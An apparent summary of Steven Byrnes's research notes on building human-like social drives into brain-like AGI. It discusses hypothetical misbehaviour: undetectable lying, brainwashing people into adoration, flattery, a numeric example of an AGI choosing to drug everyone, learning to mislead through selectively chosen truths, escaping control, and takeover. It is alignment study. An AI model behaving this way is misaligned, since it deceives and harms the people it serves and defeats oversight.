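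The evidence for this route is thin because it comes mainly from one man's account of himself. Curious people are not always keen to share what they learn. Newton, for example, worked out the calculus in the 1660s but did not publish a full account until 1704. Byrnes is also unsure how a desire turns into pride. He suspects that thoughts about one's own feelings get mixed up with thoughts about other people's. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that others share our tastes, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now thinks the cause may be how the brain handles such thoughts, and that kind of cause could last longer.

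Even on the desire-first route, the AGI would want some approval from real people, because it would be explaining things to them. Byrnes thinks this has both good and bad effects, since it could lead the AGI to respect democratic fairness but also to flatter people.

### When nobody could catch it

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time about whether an AGI would keep behaving well once it was much more powerful than people. In the notes, he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

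The pessimist argues that the desire for approval makes people cooperate only because they have similar amounts of power and can shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and he imagines this because getting caught is at least possible. On this view, a superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so nothing would hold it back. If it also wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

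The optimist replies that people also act out of pride, without planning to win anyone's admiration. Some care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist points out that some fans write stories in which the character praises them, and adds that people often go wrong when they have no social contact or unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed sane and fairly humble while governing Singapore for about thirty years. If people need occasional contact with someone who could catch them, perhaps programmers could adjust whatever creates that need in an AGI.

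Lee is a weak example because he did not have absolute power, as the optimist concedes, and because his government detained political opponents without trial. The experiments on power described earlier help only a little more, because their participants still had to live among people who could punish or reject them. The experiments do suggest that some people resist the effects of power better than others.

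The optimist's best argument draws on Byrnes's fear of getting caught in a lie, which he feels even when the other person would not mind the lie. But he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is sure he is right. This suggests that he mainly wants to live up to his idea of himself as honest and correct. One reader replied on the pessimist's behalf that someone who is sure he is right may also expect others to agree with him eventually, so he could still be hoping for their approval.

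Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if something like the desire-first route produced them. He sharply distinguishes giving an AGI such motives from making it afraid of getting caught. A ruthless AGI with that fear would wait to act until it had a very good plan.

A second argument in the notes is about whether sympathy would gradually override pride. An AGI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, but was also proud of following their norms, might slowly change the norms until they allowed it to drug everybody. The optimist answers that the AGI would notice what it was doing and disapprove. He adds that sympathy has no effect at zero strength and overrides everything else at unlimited strength, so some strength in between should work well.

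The trouble is that a good setting may not stay good. Suppose an AGI values a plan as follows:

value = strength of sympathy × pleasure produced + pride

Drugging everyone produces 100 units of pleasure and −50 of pride, and ordinary help produces 10 of pleasure and 5 of pride. If pleasure is multiplied by a strength of 0.5, drugging is worth 50 − 50 = 0 and helping is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so the AGI helps. If it then invents a drug that produces 1,000 units of pleasure, drugging is worth 500 − 50 = 450, and the AGI prefers to drug everyone even though the strength is still 0.5. To prevent this, the pride penalty would have to grow with the temptation, or pride would have to rule out some actions completely.

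### Whether to keep correcting it

Designers would also have to decide how long people should keep shaping the AGI's reactions. Suppose supervisors label its reports honest or dishonest, and it learns from the labels to feel good about being honest and bad about being dishonest. At first the reports are simple and the labels are right. Later, it writes about inventions the supervisors do not understand, and they start to label any confident report honest. If the AGI keeps learning from these labels, it will come to feel good about sounding confident.

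The designers could stop the updates before that happened, but the AGI would keep learning about the world. An AGI that had learned to feel bad about stating falsehoods might later discover that it could mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them. It would not feel bad about doing this, and no new labels would change that. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He once connected stopping the updates with kindness, but now thinks it only preserves existing reactions, much as a phobia lasts in someone who avoids what she fears.

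Designers face a similar dilemma over values. If they fix a rule such as "torture is bad", the AGI may be unable to improve its morals, and the rule may break down when its understanding of the world changes. If they fix nothing, they cannot predict what it will eventually want. Byrnes used to reject every plan because it had one of these problems. He now thinks that if designers have to choose, they should mostly keep updating the AGI's reactions and leave its values open to change, as human societies do. He would trust the AGI to foresee changes that threatened what it cared about and prevent them.

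However, an approval drive gives only limited protection against such changes. An AGI that only wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that goal until it had succeeded. People are more relaxed about changing their values, and Byrnes thinks this is because they mostly want to have the desires their friends and idols would admire. An AGI with the same attitude might change more than people do, because it could alter itself more easily.

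One reader suggested building an AGI that predicts where changes to itself would lead, so it could reject any that would end in torture. He added that it should give some weight to human feedback, or it might refuse useful changes just to protect some arbitrary idea it started with. This proposal would help only if the AGI began with fairly good values.

### What Byrnes has and has not worked out

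Byrnes has no finished plan. His favourite idea is an AGI that is curious, honest and willing to disagree with people, and that studies the dangers of superintelligence and explains the options to them. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less. The AGI would have to care enough about the future to work on the right problems, but not so much that it escaped to solve them itself. People might also ignore its advice.

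Nobody knows how to build human-like social drives into an AGI. The reward function would need a way to identify which parts of the AGI's learned model of the world represent human feelings. Programmers might give the AGI feelings of its own to compare with people's, or look inside the model and label the right parts. Both methods would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions, which nobody has. The AGI could learn some sympathy by watching videos, but it would have to talk to real people to experience their approval. Even then, it would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people of about its own strength.

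Byrnes also assumes there would be little time. In his scenario, one group has already built a powerful brain-like AGI, and others will follow within a year or two, or possibly a few months. He thinks most people now working towards such systems either dismiss the risk of extinction or believe they can easily avoid it. They would have to be willing to use a complicated reward function when a simpler one might give more impressive results sooner.

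One of Byrnes's readers thought a simpler motive would be enough. An AI that strongly preferred a small, certain gain to a gamble on a large one would rather work for people than risk a takeover. Byrnes replied that such an AI might also prefer advice that was sure to please people over honest advice that they might reject. And if it became powerful enough to be certain of winning, a takeover would no longer be a gamble.

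Byrnes next wants to study why people's personalities differ, such as why some people care about the truth while others tell their listeners what they want to hear. He thinks genes explain much of the difference by making some innate drives stronger than others. If he worked out which drives matter, programmers would have a better idea of what to write in an AGI's reward function. A reader who had looked into the subject warned him that little research connects personality with genes or the brain, so he might have to start almost from scratch.
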